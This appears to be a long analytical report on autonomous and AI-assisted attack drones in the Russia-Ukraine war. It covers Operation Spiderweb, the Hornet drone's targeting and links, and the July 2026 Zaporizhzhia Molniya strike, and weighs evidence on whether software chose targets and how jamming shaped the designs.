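On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small quadcopters in a raid it called Operation Spiderweb. Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian phone networks, much as Russian crews controlled early V2Us through Ukrainian ones. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, so the planners had to prepare for lost signals whether or not anyone jammed the drones. Signal loss is a milder problem for the Hornet, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Ukrainian units have used since spring 2026 to hunt Russian supply trucks far behind the front.

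### A raid flown over Russian phone networks

SBU agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Hired drivers, who did not know about the attack, parked the trucks near the bases. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. Launching near the bases put the targets within range, but commands and video still had to travel between Ukraine and the bases and arrived with a delay. An autopilot kept each drone level and on course until the next command arrived.

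In the Swedish military analysis *We have the technology!*, Winberg reconstructs the flights from the videos that the SBU released. The drones followed a preset route, in some cases for more than 6 km, and then held their position until a pilot took over. The pilot steered the drone to a bomber, landed it on a weak spot and set off the charge. Onboard navigation was therefore part of the normal plan as well as a backup. Winberg adds that the bases were not prepared to jam mobile phone signals, which probably helped many pilots keep control to the end.

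Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the SBU's pilots trained for months and studied plans of the aircraft with the weak spots marked. In the SBU's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, says its best operators gathered at a control point for the attack and the drones had "several types of communication".

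### What the drones did when the signal dropped

Three days after the raid, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) published footage of the strikes, as Protz (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web*. The SBU wrote in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal", and that the warhead went off automatically when a drone reached and touched "a specific target". Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) translates the last phrase as "a specifically designated target", which suggests more strongly that a person had picked the target beforehand.

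The statement implies that at least one drone reached a target after losing its signal. But the SBU did not name a base or an aircraft, or say how many drones lost contact or why. Possible causes include jamming and poor phone coverage.

The SBU's description would also fit drones without software that can recognise a bomber. Winberg suggests that the preset route could have ended where earlier intelligence placed a parked aircraft. The drone would land there and explode, which would look like AI to an observer even though people had set the coordinates in advance. If the bomber had moved, the drone would miss it.

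Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* makes a much stronger claim than the SBU. It reports that when a drone's signal lagged or failed, software trained on pictures of bombers compared the camera view with a stored target, and the drone struck when the two matched. Winberg traces a similar story, about training on Soviet aircraft in a Ukrainian museum, to a Turkish social media account that gave no source. CSIS considers such training likely but says there is no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted autonomous strike. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, also found no direct evidence of machine vision in the final approach, though it thought the SBU might have used it.

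The videos can't rule out a successful strike without a pilot, because they come mainly from drones that kept their connection. A drone that lost the phone network would normally have stopped sending pictures too, so it would have left no footage of its strike. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) describes only one complete flight, in *SSU releases new video from special operation ‘Spider Web’*. That drone flew from the cabin roof to a Tu-22M3 bomber at Belaya, and the SBU does not mention a lost signal.

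The SBU claimed that the drones hit 41 aircraft. Janes compared the videos with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Satellite images can confirm that a bomber burned, but not whether the pilot still had a connection when the drone hit it. Nobody has publicly identified an aircraft that a drone struck after losing its signal. The raid is therefore a documented case of planning for link loss and, at most, a probable case of an attack completed without a link.

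### How the Hornet keeps a link 100 km behind the front

The Hornet comes from Perennial Autonomy, another of Eric Schmidt's drone ventures. It has a polystyrene body and a wingspan of about 2 metres, and it costs $5,000 to $6,000. Crews launch it from a catapult. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) cites an officer in the drone department of Ukraine's Azov corps, who said the basic model reaches only 50 km. His unit modified it over the winter and began using the new version in combat in January or February 2026. By June, he said, the unit's drones could fly up to 250 km.

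The France 24 Observers examined 13 strike videos posted by various Ukrainian units (published in English by Modern Ghana as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). Nine of the strikes took place more than 80 km from the front. Because the units chose which videos to publish, the sample is not a reliable guide to what share of Hornets fly that far, but it does show that such strikes happened repeatedly.

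An ordinary radio link from the ground could hardly reach those nine. Russian bloggers say that Hornets usually patrol at about 200 metres. Over flat country, a drone at that height drops below the horizon of a 10-metre antenna at roughly 70 km, or at about 42 km if it flies at 50 metres. The antenna is also on the Ukrainian side of the front, which adds to the distance. The crew therefore needs a relay or a satellite link, unless the drone finishes the mission on its own.

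According to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics*, Azov fitted Hornets with Starlink terminals, which significantly increased their range and resistance to jamming. The Azov officer said his unit also uses other communication systems, which he would not name. In *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) describes another middle-strike drone, the Zozulia, which crews can fly by satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine.

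The modification that extended the Hornet's range also gave the pilot a way to stay in contact with it, so a strike 100 km behind the front is not evidence that the drone was operating without a pilot. Onboard functions still matter if that contact fails, and some Russian vehicles carry jammers. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), a profile based largely on Russian studies of wreckage, reports that the drone can lock on to a target at an average of 300 to 500 metres. At its top diving speed of 200 km/h, it covers that distance in five to nine seconds, so a small jammer on a truck usually starts to work too late.

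### What the strikes did to Russian supply

The open-source group Tochnyi located 55 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in April 2026 and 130 in May, according to the Kyiv Independent. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson restricted non-essential traffic on the R-280, the main coastal road from Russia to Crimea, because of the drones. Filling stations in Sevastopol ran out of petrol, and drivers queued for fuel in Melitopol and Mariupol. The Russian military blogger Alexander Kharchenko admitted that "logistics is seriously disrupted", which carries some weight because he supports the Russian side.

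The direct loss of cargo looks smaller. In a BBC Verify article that The Star (2026) republished, Robert Tollast of RUSI cited an estimate that some brigades need up to 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day. Tochnyi's count of 130 strikes in May works out to about four a day. If each strike destroyed a truck carrying 10 tonnes, Russia lost some 40 tonnes a day along all these roads, or 4% of what one such brigade may need. The real losses were certainly higher, since Tochnyi could count only the strikes it could map. Even so, closed roads, detours and depots moved further back probably disrupted Russian supply more than the loss of cargo did.

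In late spring Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that the mid-range campaign would clearly have some effect on Russian offensives, but that its overall impact was still unclear. In June the Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the campaign had impeded Russian advances. The campaign kept growing, and 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* (2026) reported in early September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. Later that month Farrell found that the strikes on supply traffic continued daily, but warned that Ukraine could lose its advantage.

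It is hard to say how much of the effect comes from AI, because the Hornet is also cheap and plentiful, and Ukraine flies several other middle-strike drones over the same roads. Okunev spent several days with a crew from the Omega special forces for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. The unit's deputy commander for drones, call sign Chicago, said it now made as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. He gave the Hornet much of the credit but also cited better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence and faster decisions.

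### The defence ministry's account

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described how middle-strike drones in general use AI. Before launch, software plans a route around Russian radars and air defences. More than 50 km behind the front, where Russian forces often jam or spoof satellite navigation, the drone relies on visual navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* adds that an operator flies the drone at first and the onboard system takes over when the drone reaches the target area.

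A neural network then searches the video for particular kinds of equipment. The ministry said that if the target is an air-defence position, the AI finds the launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and steers the dive. Taken literally, this is target selection, because a position may contain several vehicles and the software selects one. But Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, reports that the AI locks on when it identifies "the designated equipment or structure", which suggests that people have already specified what to hit. The ministry did not say whether an operator has to approve the lock before the drone dives.

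Parts of the ministry's description may not apply to the Hornet. The ministry said the networks distinguish real equipment from decoys partly by engine heat, which requires a thermal camera. Shumlianskyi's profile lists two daytime cameras on the Hornet and mentions thermal cameras only as an experiment that Russian sources reported in early spring.

After the ministry's explanation, RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports the destruction of the Chongar Bridge, which linked Crimea to the mainland. A bridge is a poor example of AI choosing a target because its location is already mapped. A drone sent to attack one needs good navigation and an aiming point, and people can supply both before launch.

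### Who chooses the truck?

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the France 24 Observers that the Hornet's "partial AI guidance allows it to independently select its target". He said it could recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle even without a connection to the pilot, but he also said that "the precise role of AI in the drone's operation remains unclear". The journalists reached a similar view. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the system with them, and the Ukrainian army did not answer their questions.

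*Middle-strike operations*, an undated page from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, partly supports Barros. It names the Hornet among drones that can fly autonomously in the last kilometres, "scanning the terrain and independently identifying targets", but does not say whether an operator still has to approve the strike.

The Azov officer is the best source on this because his unit flies the drone. He told Altman that in autonomous mode the AI can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator, which makes it possible to launch several drones at once. His unit sends drones to a section of road in "hunting mode", with priorities from intelligence about which vehicles to look for. He also described the arrangement as "man in the loop", since the unit did not want to rely too much on AI and its policy left the decision "exclusively" to the operator. Moments earlier he had said that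 a person "usually" makes the decision, which doesn't quite agree with "exclusively" and leaves open the possibility of an autonomous strike.

In most descriptions of actual attacks, a person chooses the target. The Omega operator whom Okunev watched gave a "confirm" command and put a cursor over the vehicle, and the drone then guided itself. Shumlianskyi writes that the software shows the operator what kinds of target it has found and the operator decides which to engage. The German newspaper BILD, as relayed by UNITED24 Media, also describes targets being marked automatically before an operator gives approval over Starlink. Axe mentions only terminal guidance after the operator loses contact, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says drones of this class home in "semi-autonomously".

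But Okunev also writes, in a passage on Chicago's reasons for the unit's success, that the Hornet handles detection, guidance and impact in "fully automated modes". That could mean that the drone needs no operator, or that each of these steps is automatic once the operator has confirmed a target.

Russian evidence also doesn't settle whether the Hornet selects its own targets. Shumlianskyi cites cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, and infers that soldiers may be on the software's priority list. A pilot with a working video link could have made the same change. Russian crews have painted trucks in black and white stripes to confuse the recognition software, which might help even if the software only prompts an operator. In October, Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reported a Russian drone designer's view that the Hornet has no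 "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. He may be right, but a preset algorithm can still select a truck as a target.

Barros may be describing what the Hornet can do, while the crews describe what they normally do, which would explain much of the disagreement. If so, the drone can probably select a target itself, but an operator usually does so over a satellite link. Neither the manufacturer nor the units have said whether a Hornet would abandon the mission or keep hunting if it lost its link before anyone had confirmed a target.

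### Why video of the dive cannot settle it

In the published videos, a red square appears around a truck and the drone dives. The square would look the same whether the pilot drew it, the software proposed it and the pilot agreed, or the software acted alone. The pilot's approval may be a single button press that doesn't show in the video. Units also edit their videos before posting them, and they can easily cut the seconds before the lock, when the pilot or the software chooses the target.

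The videos are also a biased sample, as they were for the airfield raid. The crew receives video from the attacking drone only while the link works, so the public mostly sees attacks that a person could have watched live. An attack by a Hornet that had lost all contact would not appear among them. If the picture cuts out just before impact, as in one Azov video that the Kyiv Independent describes, the link may have failed, the charge may have exploded, or an editor may have ended the clip there.

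Filming from a second drone solves only part of this problem. The Azov officer mentioned a video in which one drone films the target while another hits it. Such footage can record a strike even after the attacking drone has lost its link, but, as with the Kargu-2 and the V2U, it doesn't show who or what chose the target. An investigator would also need records of the operator's commands and the state of the link, with timestamps synchronized to the video.

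## Zaporizhzhia, July 2026: the strike that killed three civilians

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 km from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that no pilot had been flying it, citing Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and that, once it got close, its software chose which object to hit, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall instead.

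The victims' names and the time and place of the strike are known, and investigators had wreckage to examine. Neither the Libyan case nor the test near Chasiv Yar has all of this evidence. It is harder to establish what the software did in the last few seconds and whether that contributed to the deaths.

### The Molniya and its new version

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, and Russia builds it in large numbers. At first Russian crews used it against Zaporizhzhia only by day. Ukrinform's *Russians attacked Zaporizhzhia with Molniya drone* quotes the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, on the first night attack, which came after the drone was fitted with a night camera. A pilot flies the ordinary version remotely, using a radio link to the drone's antenna.

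Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing an autonomous version of the Molniya drone over the city in May 2026. According to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), Ukrainian interceptor drones first brought some down in late June. The article reads partly as publicity for the interceptors' manufacturer, but it names the Ukrainian units involved. Those units said the Russians typically launched up to ten at a time. They identified the operator, based on preliminary information, as Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade, known as "Varyag".

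On 1 July, BlackSeaNews's *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026) relayed a photograph from Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had reported on the V2U. It showed a Molniya with no control antenna that had struck a site in Ukraine. Two days later, he wrote that Russia had begun using this version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026) quotes his advice that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Such detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so they cannot detect one that sends none.

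### What happened on 6 July

The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. Bubynets was running for cover, according to Kramer. The two men later died of their wounds.

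Officials described the strike somewhat differently on the day. 24 Канал reported at 09:57 that a petrol station had been hit and three people wounded. By evening the governor had reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and RBC-Ukraine quoted him as saying that the drone had struck the station's grounds and damaged cars there. Glavnoe published an emergency-service photograph of one of the cars. Neither RBC-Ukraine nor Glavnoe mentioned a wall or artificial intelligence.

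Both accounts could be right if the wall is close enough to the station for the blast to have reached the cars. Or another drone in the group may have hit the station, since it is unclear what happened to the others. The governor may also have given a rough location on a day when he had little time to investigate. Kramer's account is more detailed and draws on a later examination, so it is probably more reliable about where the drone ended up.

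### Why investigators think nobody was flying it

The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. An explosion can destroy an antenna, so its absence from the fatal drone's debris would be weak evidence that the drone was built without one. But some Molniyas had come down without exploding, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also reports that before 6 July Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna. A fibre-optic drone doesn't need an antenna either, but investigators are very unlikely to have missed its cable in an intact wreck.

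The group's radio silence is evidence against remote piloting that doesn't depend on the debris. Detectors picked up no transmissions from any of the six or so drones in flight, and a pilot who receives no video has nothing to steer by, even if commands can still reach the drone. Detectors can miss a signal on an unusual frequency, but it would be a strange coincidence if they had missed one from a type of drone that also had no antenna.

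Together, the missing antenna and the silence make it very unlikely that anyone was piloting the drone live. They also mean that nobody could have called off the attack after launch. They do not show that the drone chose its target, since a drone flying to coordinates a planner entered beforehand would be just as silent.

### What the computer was for

The investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robotics and machine vision. The drone therefore probably did more than fly to preprogrammed coordinates. An autopilot can fly to coordinates with far less computing power, and DroneXL concludes that a drone doing only that would have no use for a Jetson.

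But visual navigation alone would be reason enough to fit such a computer, as it was for the V2U, in which Ukrainian intelligence had found the same kind. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted and that they could see terrain images stored on it, which let the drone follow landmarks.

The claim that the drone selected its own target therefore depends on the code. The officials said they had examined code on the module that showed which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. No other published evidence shows whether the drone selected its target or only navigated to it on its own.

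One rival explanation is that a planner looked up the petrol station's tanks on a map and gave the drone their coordinates, and that it flew there by visual navigation. This would be a sensible way to attack a target that doesn't move. It fits the missing antenna, the silence, the computer and the terrain images. It doesn't fully explain the list of target types, but the developers may have loaded the same software onto every drone and switched on only the navigation for some flights. The code shows which functions the drone had, but only its settings or a record of the flight would show which ones it used on 6 July.

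Alternatively, the crew may have loaded a picture of one particular tank, and the drone may have searched the view near the station until something matched. The software would then have found an object that a person had already chosen. Some expert descriptions would fit this. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". In September Lenta.ru relayed Beskrestnov's description of Molniyas that carry the parameters of wanted targets, meaning certain buildings and vehicles. "Specific" and "certain" could each refer to one object or to one kind of object.

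Training in a simulator makes more sense if the drone was learning to recognize a kind of object than if it was matching a single stored picture, because such training is mainly used to show a network many examples from many angles. The officials also used the word "types", which makes a single stored picture less likely. The table compares the explanations with the reported evidence.

| Explanation | Who chose the exact object | Missing antenna and radio silence | Computer and terrain images | List of target types |
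|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates, reached by visual navigation | A planner, before launch | Fit | Fit | Has no purpose on this flight |
| Stored picture of one object | A planner, before launch | Fit | Fit | Fits poorly |
| Recognition of a type of object | The software, near the station | Fit | Fit | Fits |

If the officials described the code accurately, recognition of a type is the best explanation. Recognition would also be useful on a drone with a fixed destination. If visual navigation brought the drone to within 20 metres of the right spot, it would be close enough to find a petrol station but not to hit a tank a few metres long. Recognition could correct the remaining error.

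The same drones may not always work this way. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had also aimed its autonomous drones at military recruitment offices. Unlike propane tanks, which have a distinctive shape, these offices often look like any others, so a network could hardly learn to recognise the type from the air. The drones seem more likely to have used coordinates or a stored picture of the building.

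Officials were not certain what the drone's target was on 6 July. Kramer reports that it was "most likely" propane tanks, and elsewhere mentions pumps among the objects Russia had been aiming at. The drone never reached any of them, so its target could not be identified from what it hit.

### What reporters and Nvidia could check

Ukrainian officials showed reporters from The New York Times the debris of two Molniyas that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computers inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. This is good evidence that Russia was fitting Molniyas with the module, and it doesn't rely on Ukraine to identify the component.

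Neither of those drones was the one that killed people. Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. The terrain images and the code have not been published either, so outsiders know of them only through the officials who examined them. Outsiders can't check how many types the list included, whether it had a category for people, or what the program was meant to do if it found nothing it recognised.

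It is also unclear how the module remained readable after the drone exploded. Small computers sometimes survive a blast, especially when the charge is elsewhere in the aircraft. But Russia had apparently tried to stop anyone from examining these drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that, according to Beskrestnov, an intercepted Molniya had a separate circuit designed to destroy it if someone opened the cover. Leaving the data unencrypted therefore seems careless, although the developers may have expected the explosion to destroy it.

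Kramer writes that the unencrypted module came from the attack itself. If the investigators instead read the code on an intact drone and assumed that the fatal one carried the same, the code would still be informative about the model, but its link to the three deaths would be weaker.

Nvidia's other statements concern the module's supply, not how the drone behaved. The company called it a consumer-grade product for "students, developers and startups" and said it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely. It costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider, Nvidia also said it cannot track where each unit goes after sale. On 12 August Ukrainian intelligence reported finding another Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, with markings that dated it to March 2025. The West had already restricted such exports to Russia by then, so at least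 that unit got past the controls.

### The decisions people made

People chose the city, the petrol station and the time of the attack. If the account of the code is right, they also chose the types of object the drone would attack. That left the software to choose among the objects at the station. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written database entry, wrongly states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

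The software therefore had much less freedom than in the test near Chasiv Yar that Alexander Kokhanovskyy described, where people reportedly chose only a stretch of the front. Whether the Zaporizhzhia strike was fully autonomous depends on what counts as the target. A person chose the petrol station, but nobody chose or approved a particular fuel tank. An artillery officer would probably call the station the target and the tank the aim point. That reading is reasonable for a small site with only petrol pumps, fuel tanks and customers, but it would be less reasonable if the drone had been free to choose among the objects in a whole district.

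It was also the human choice that put civilians in danger. Russia had been attacking petrol stations across Ukraine, with or without onboard targeting. Ukrnafta (2026), which runs a large chain, said Russian attacks had destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN, according to DroneXL, that Russian drones had hit stations in her city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people.

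The 6 July strike accounts for three of those deaths. UNN reported that another drone set fire to a station on 9 July and killed one person, which would bring the total to four. It is not known how many of the 54 hits came from autonomous drones, so the figures can't show whether these were more or less dangerous to bystanders than piloted ones.

Kramer reports that it is not clear why Russia chose petrol stations for the tests. They may have been convenient because the results are easy to see. A drone that sends nothing back leaves its developers with no recording of where it hit. They could learn that from the news if it struck a known site in a large city, where officials and residents post photographs within hours. Serhiy Minaiev, the colonel who commands the city's air defences, told The New York Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so they could fix them.

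### Did target selection cause the deaths?

The crash into the wall looks like a navigation failure. According to the investigators, the drone was flying to the station and failed to avoid a building in its path. A drone flying the same route to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. If so, this drone's ability to recognise propane tanks played no part in the deaths of Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. They died because someone sent an explosive drone among apartment buildings with software that could not reliably avoid the buildings.

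Target selection could still have affected the route. If the software had already detected a tank beyond the building, it would have turned the drone towards it, and that turn might have put the corner of the building in the drone's path. Software that keeps an object in the centre of the picture doesn't necessarily measure the clearance beside the wing. The accounts do not specify whether the drone had locked on to anything before it crashed.

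A third possibility, which nobody in these reports has raised, is that the software misidentified something near the wall as a tank and targeted it. To an observer, that would look the same as a navigation failure. The module might contain a record of the camera footage and how the software interpreted it, but Ukrainian officials have described only the stored images and the code.

Navigation failure is the most likely of these explanations because the investigators describe it, and the alternatives require another event that no published evidence supports. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the drone was aiming at people.

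A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall in time, and perhaps the people beside it. But steering around the building would have taken the drone on to a petrol station mid-morning, with customers' cars on the forecourt, so the attack would have endangered civilians even if everything had worked.

### Bondar's claim to a first

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system caused civilian deaths. Her description would hold even if bad navigation caused the deaths, because it does not depend on the system having chosen the target. She also called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The photographs support that judgement about the Russian programme better than they support any account of the last seconds on 6 July.

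The word "documented" also matters, because earlier V2U attacks may have killed civilians without anyone tracing the deaths to a particular drone. Officials announced two of the Zaporizhzhia deaths on the day of the strike, but the link to autonomous targeting became public only seven weeks later. If the module had burned, the strike might have remained one of the 54.

Some outlets broadened the claim. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop", omitting the qualifiers "documented" and "civilian". Those qualifiers matter because V2Us without modems had been flying since at least September 2025 and could have killed soldiers without anyone observing it. Bondar's statement also doesn't cover Ukrainian drones. Meduza notes that Ukraine has tested self-targeting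 systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

### Jamming, Russian coverage and later attacks

This drone had no pilot from the start, so jamming did not cause it to take over from one, but jamming may well explain why Russia built it that way. Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that AI lets Molniyas complete attacks through heavy jamming and reach targets deep behind the Ukrainian front. But even without jamming, a radio link over 14 km would tend to fail as a drone descended behind apartment buildings. Radio silence also meant that detectors gave no warning, and a wave of ten drones without pilots needs only the people who launch them. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets.

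Ukrainian forces have therefore had to shoot these drones down, which requires detecting them first. Euromaidan Press reports that the new Molniya is also hard to spot by radar or by its heat, so crews may notice it only when it is nearly over its target.

Russian media treated the drone as a success. On 1 July, five days before the deaths, Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) presented the Molniya without an antenna as an example of Russian industry making its drones less vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming. Lenta.ru's September article repeated Beskrestnov's statement that Molniyas search for targets autonomously. It did not dispute the statement or mention the people killed in Zaporizhzhia. Both reports take their facts about the drone from Beskrestnov, and neither is an official reply to Ukraine's account of the strike, so they don't count as Russian confirmation.

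By September, Beskrestnov was describing the autonomous Molniya as a weapon in active use, no longer as a test. He said a crew could send one into enemy territory and do nothing more, because it navigated visually, without satellite signals. He gave no figures for how many Russia was launching or how often they hit their targets.

Russia was also extending the reach of its piloted Molniyas over the same period. According to Lenta.ru, Beskrestnov wrote in July that Russian forces had begun to control Molniyas through Gerberas, larger drones with a longer range. Lenta.ru also mentions a Molniya that flew 120 km that month, avoided jammed areas and destroyed its target, but doesn't specify whether anyone was steering it. Since piloted and autonomous Molniyas are both in use, investigators can't assume that one found far behind the front was autonomous and would have to check each wreck for an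 antenna.

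## What the cases share, and how far jamming explains them

The six cases differ most in who or what chose the target. The table gives the best-supported reading of each. The airfield raid and the Hornet have separate rows because the drones worked differently.

| Case | Who chose the object | Link at the strike | Could anyone abort? | Part jamming played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 (Kargu-2) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None reported against the drone |
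| Ukrainian FPVs with terminal guidance | The pilot | Sometimes lost during the dive | Until the command link failed | The main reason for the guidance |
| Test near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | The software, by one second-hand account | None | No | A possible reason for the design |
| V2U, 2025 | A pilot, a planner or the software | Phone network on early drones, none on some later ones | Only on drones with a modem | A likely reason for the onboard navigation |
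| Airfield raid, June 2025 | A pilot, or planners in advance | Usually; some drones lost it on the way | Usually | None established |
| Hornet, 2026 | Usually an operator | Usually, often by satellite | While the link lasted | One reason for the onboard navigation and guidance |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the petrol station; the software probably chose an object there | None | No | A likely reason for the design |

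The entry for the Hornet's link is based on Russian footage as well as its crews' accounts. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reproduces a frame from a video by Rubicon, a Russian drone unit. The frame shows a Hornet with a Starlink terminal in the sights of a Russian interceptor.

No public evidence shows that, in any of the six cases, jamming cut a drone off from its pilot in mid-flight and the drone then picked a target by itself. When a drone is known to have lost contact with its pilot on the way, a person had probably already chosen the target. The drones whose software reportedly chose the target had no pilot.

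### A fallback, a precaution, or no link at all

Some drones use autonomy as a fallback, with the computer taking over from the pilot only when the link fails. The SBU said some drones in the airfield raid switched to a preset route after losing their signal. X-Drone's quadcopters may have a more dangerous fallback, since the company's founder said they could find and attack targets on their own if communications failed.

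What a drone does after losing its link depends on its programming. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, report that some jammed drones keep flying while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian officer, call sign Secret, told them that his unit stops jamming when a drone turns back and starts again when it returns, until the drone runs out of fuel. Software that kept the drone on course would defeat this tactic, so jamming gives designers a direct reason to add a fallback, but much less reason to let the software choose a target.

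Terminal guidance is better described as a precaution, because the pilot expects to lose the link and hands over control while it still works. Visual navigation on Ukraine's middle-strike drones is also a precaution, since planners prepare it before launch.

The later V2Us and the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no link at all, and the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar reportedly had none either. Jamming a pilot's signal therefore could not have triggered anything on these drones in flight. It could only have influenced their designers, who may also have had other kinds of electronic attack in mind. A drone with no receiver is immune, for example, to an attack Secret described: he said that for a time his unit sent Russian drones a false order to reconnect to their operator, after which they fell to the ground.

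The Libyan case can't be sorted this way, because the UN Panel's phrase about attacking "without requiring data connectivity" would fit either a drone that switched to autonomy after losing its link or one launched without a link.

### How many drones jamming brings down

The claim that jamming forced the shift to autonomy assumes that jamming stops enough drones to matter. It did on Jajcay's team in 2024 and 2025, where enemy jamming caused 31% of sorties to fail, more than half of the 57% that failed overall. If the jammed drones had hit as often as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. More than a third of sorties would still have failed for other reasons, such as the faulty parts that Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* highlights from his account.

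No reliable figure exists for either army as a whole, and one team's losses in 2024 and 2025 may be a poor guide to late 2026. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage in this contest is temporary. In mid-2025 Max Makarchuk of Brave1 said that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. The article does not include a figure from him or his view of how much of the decline was due to jamming.

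Counting lost drones also misses part of jamming's effect. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps showing that Russian drones began to detour around his unit's position after it set up a new jammer. These detours don't appear in any loss rate, but they use up some of a drone's range.

### Cable instead of software

Jamming also led both armies to look for links that a jammer can't break, of which fibre-optic cable has been the most successful so far. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), Russian fibre-optic drones became a serious problem for Ukraine from mid-2024 because they were precise, resistant to jamming and simple enough to build in large numbers. In spring 2025 they were instrumental in attacks on Ukrainian supply routes in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukrainian troops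 had entered the previous August. Euromaidan Press says Russia used them to retake most of the territory it had lost there, though that gives one weapon a lot of credit for a campaign that also took infantry and artillery.

The cable also overcame a problem unrelated to jamming. Radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov explained that trees had made it very hard for Russian pilots to control radio drones in the Serebrianskyi forest, so Ukrainian trucks had been fairly safe on its roads. Fibre-optic drones ended that protection, even though branches sometimes snagged the cable and cut the drone off. Russian units then jammed Ukrainian drones while flying their own by cable, and used fibre-optic drones to knock out jammers before sending in radio-controlled ones.

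Ukrainian interest in AI guidance fell sharply at about the time Russia began using fibre-optic drones. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine saw the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in March 2024. Interest had dropped by June, after a company sold cheap kits without training and units found that the guidance didn't work. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, considered fibre optics "far more effective" than AI targeting.

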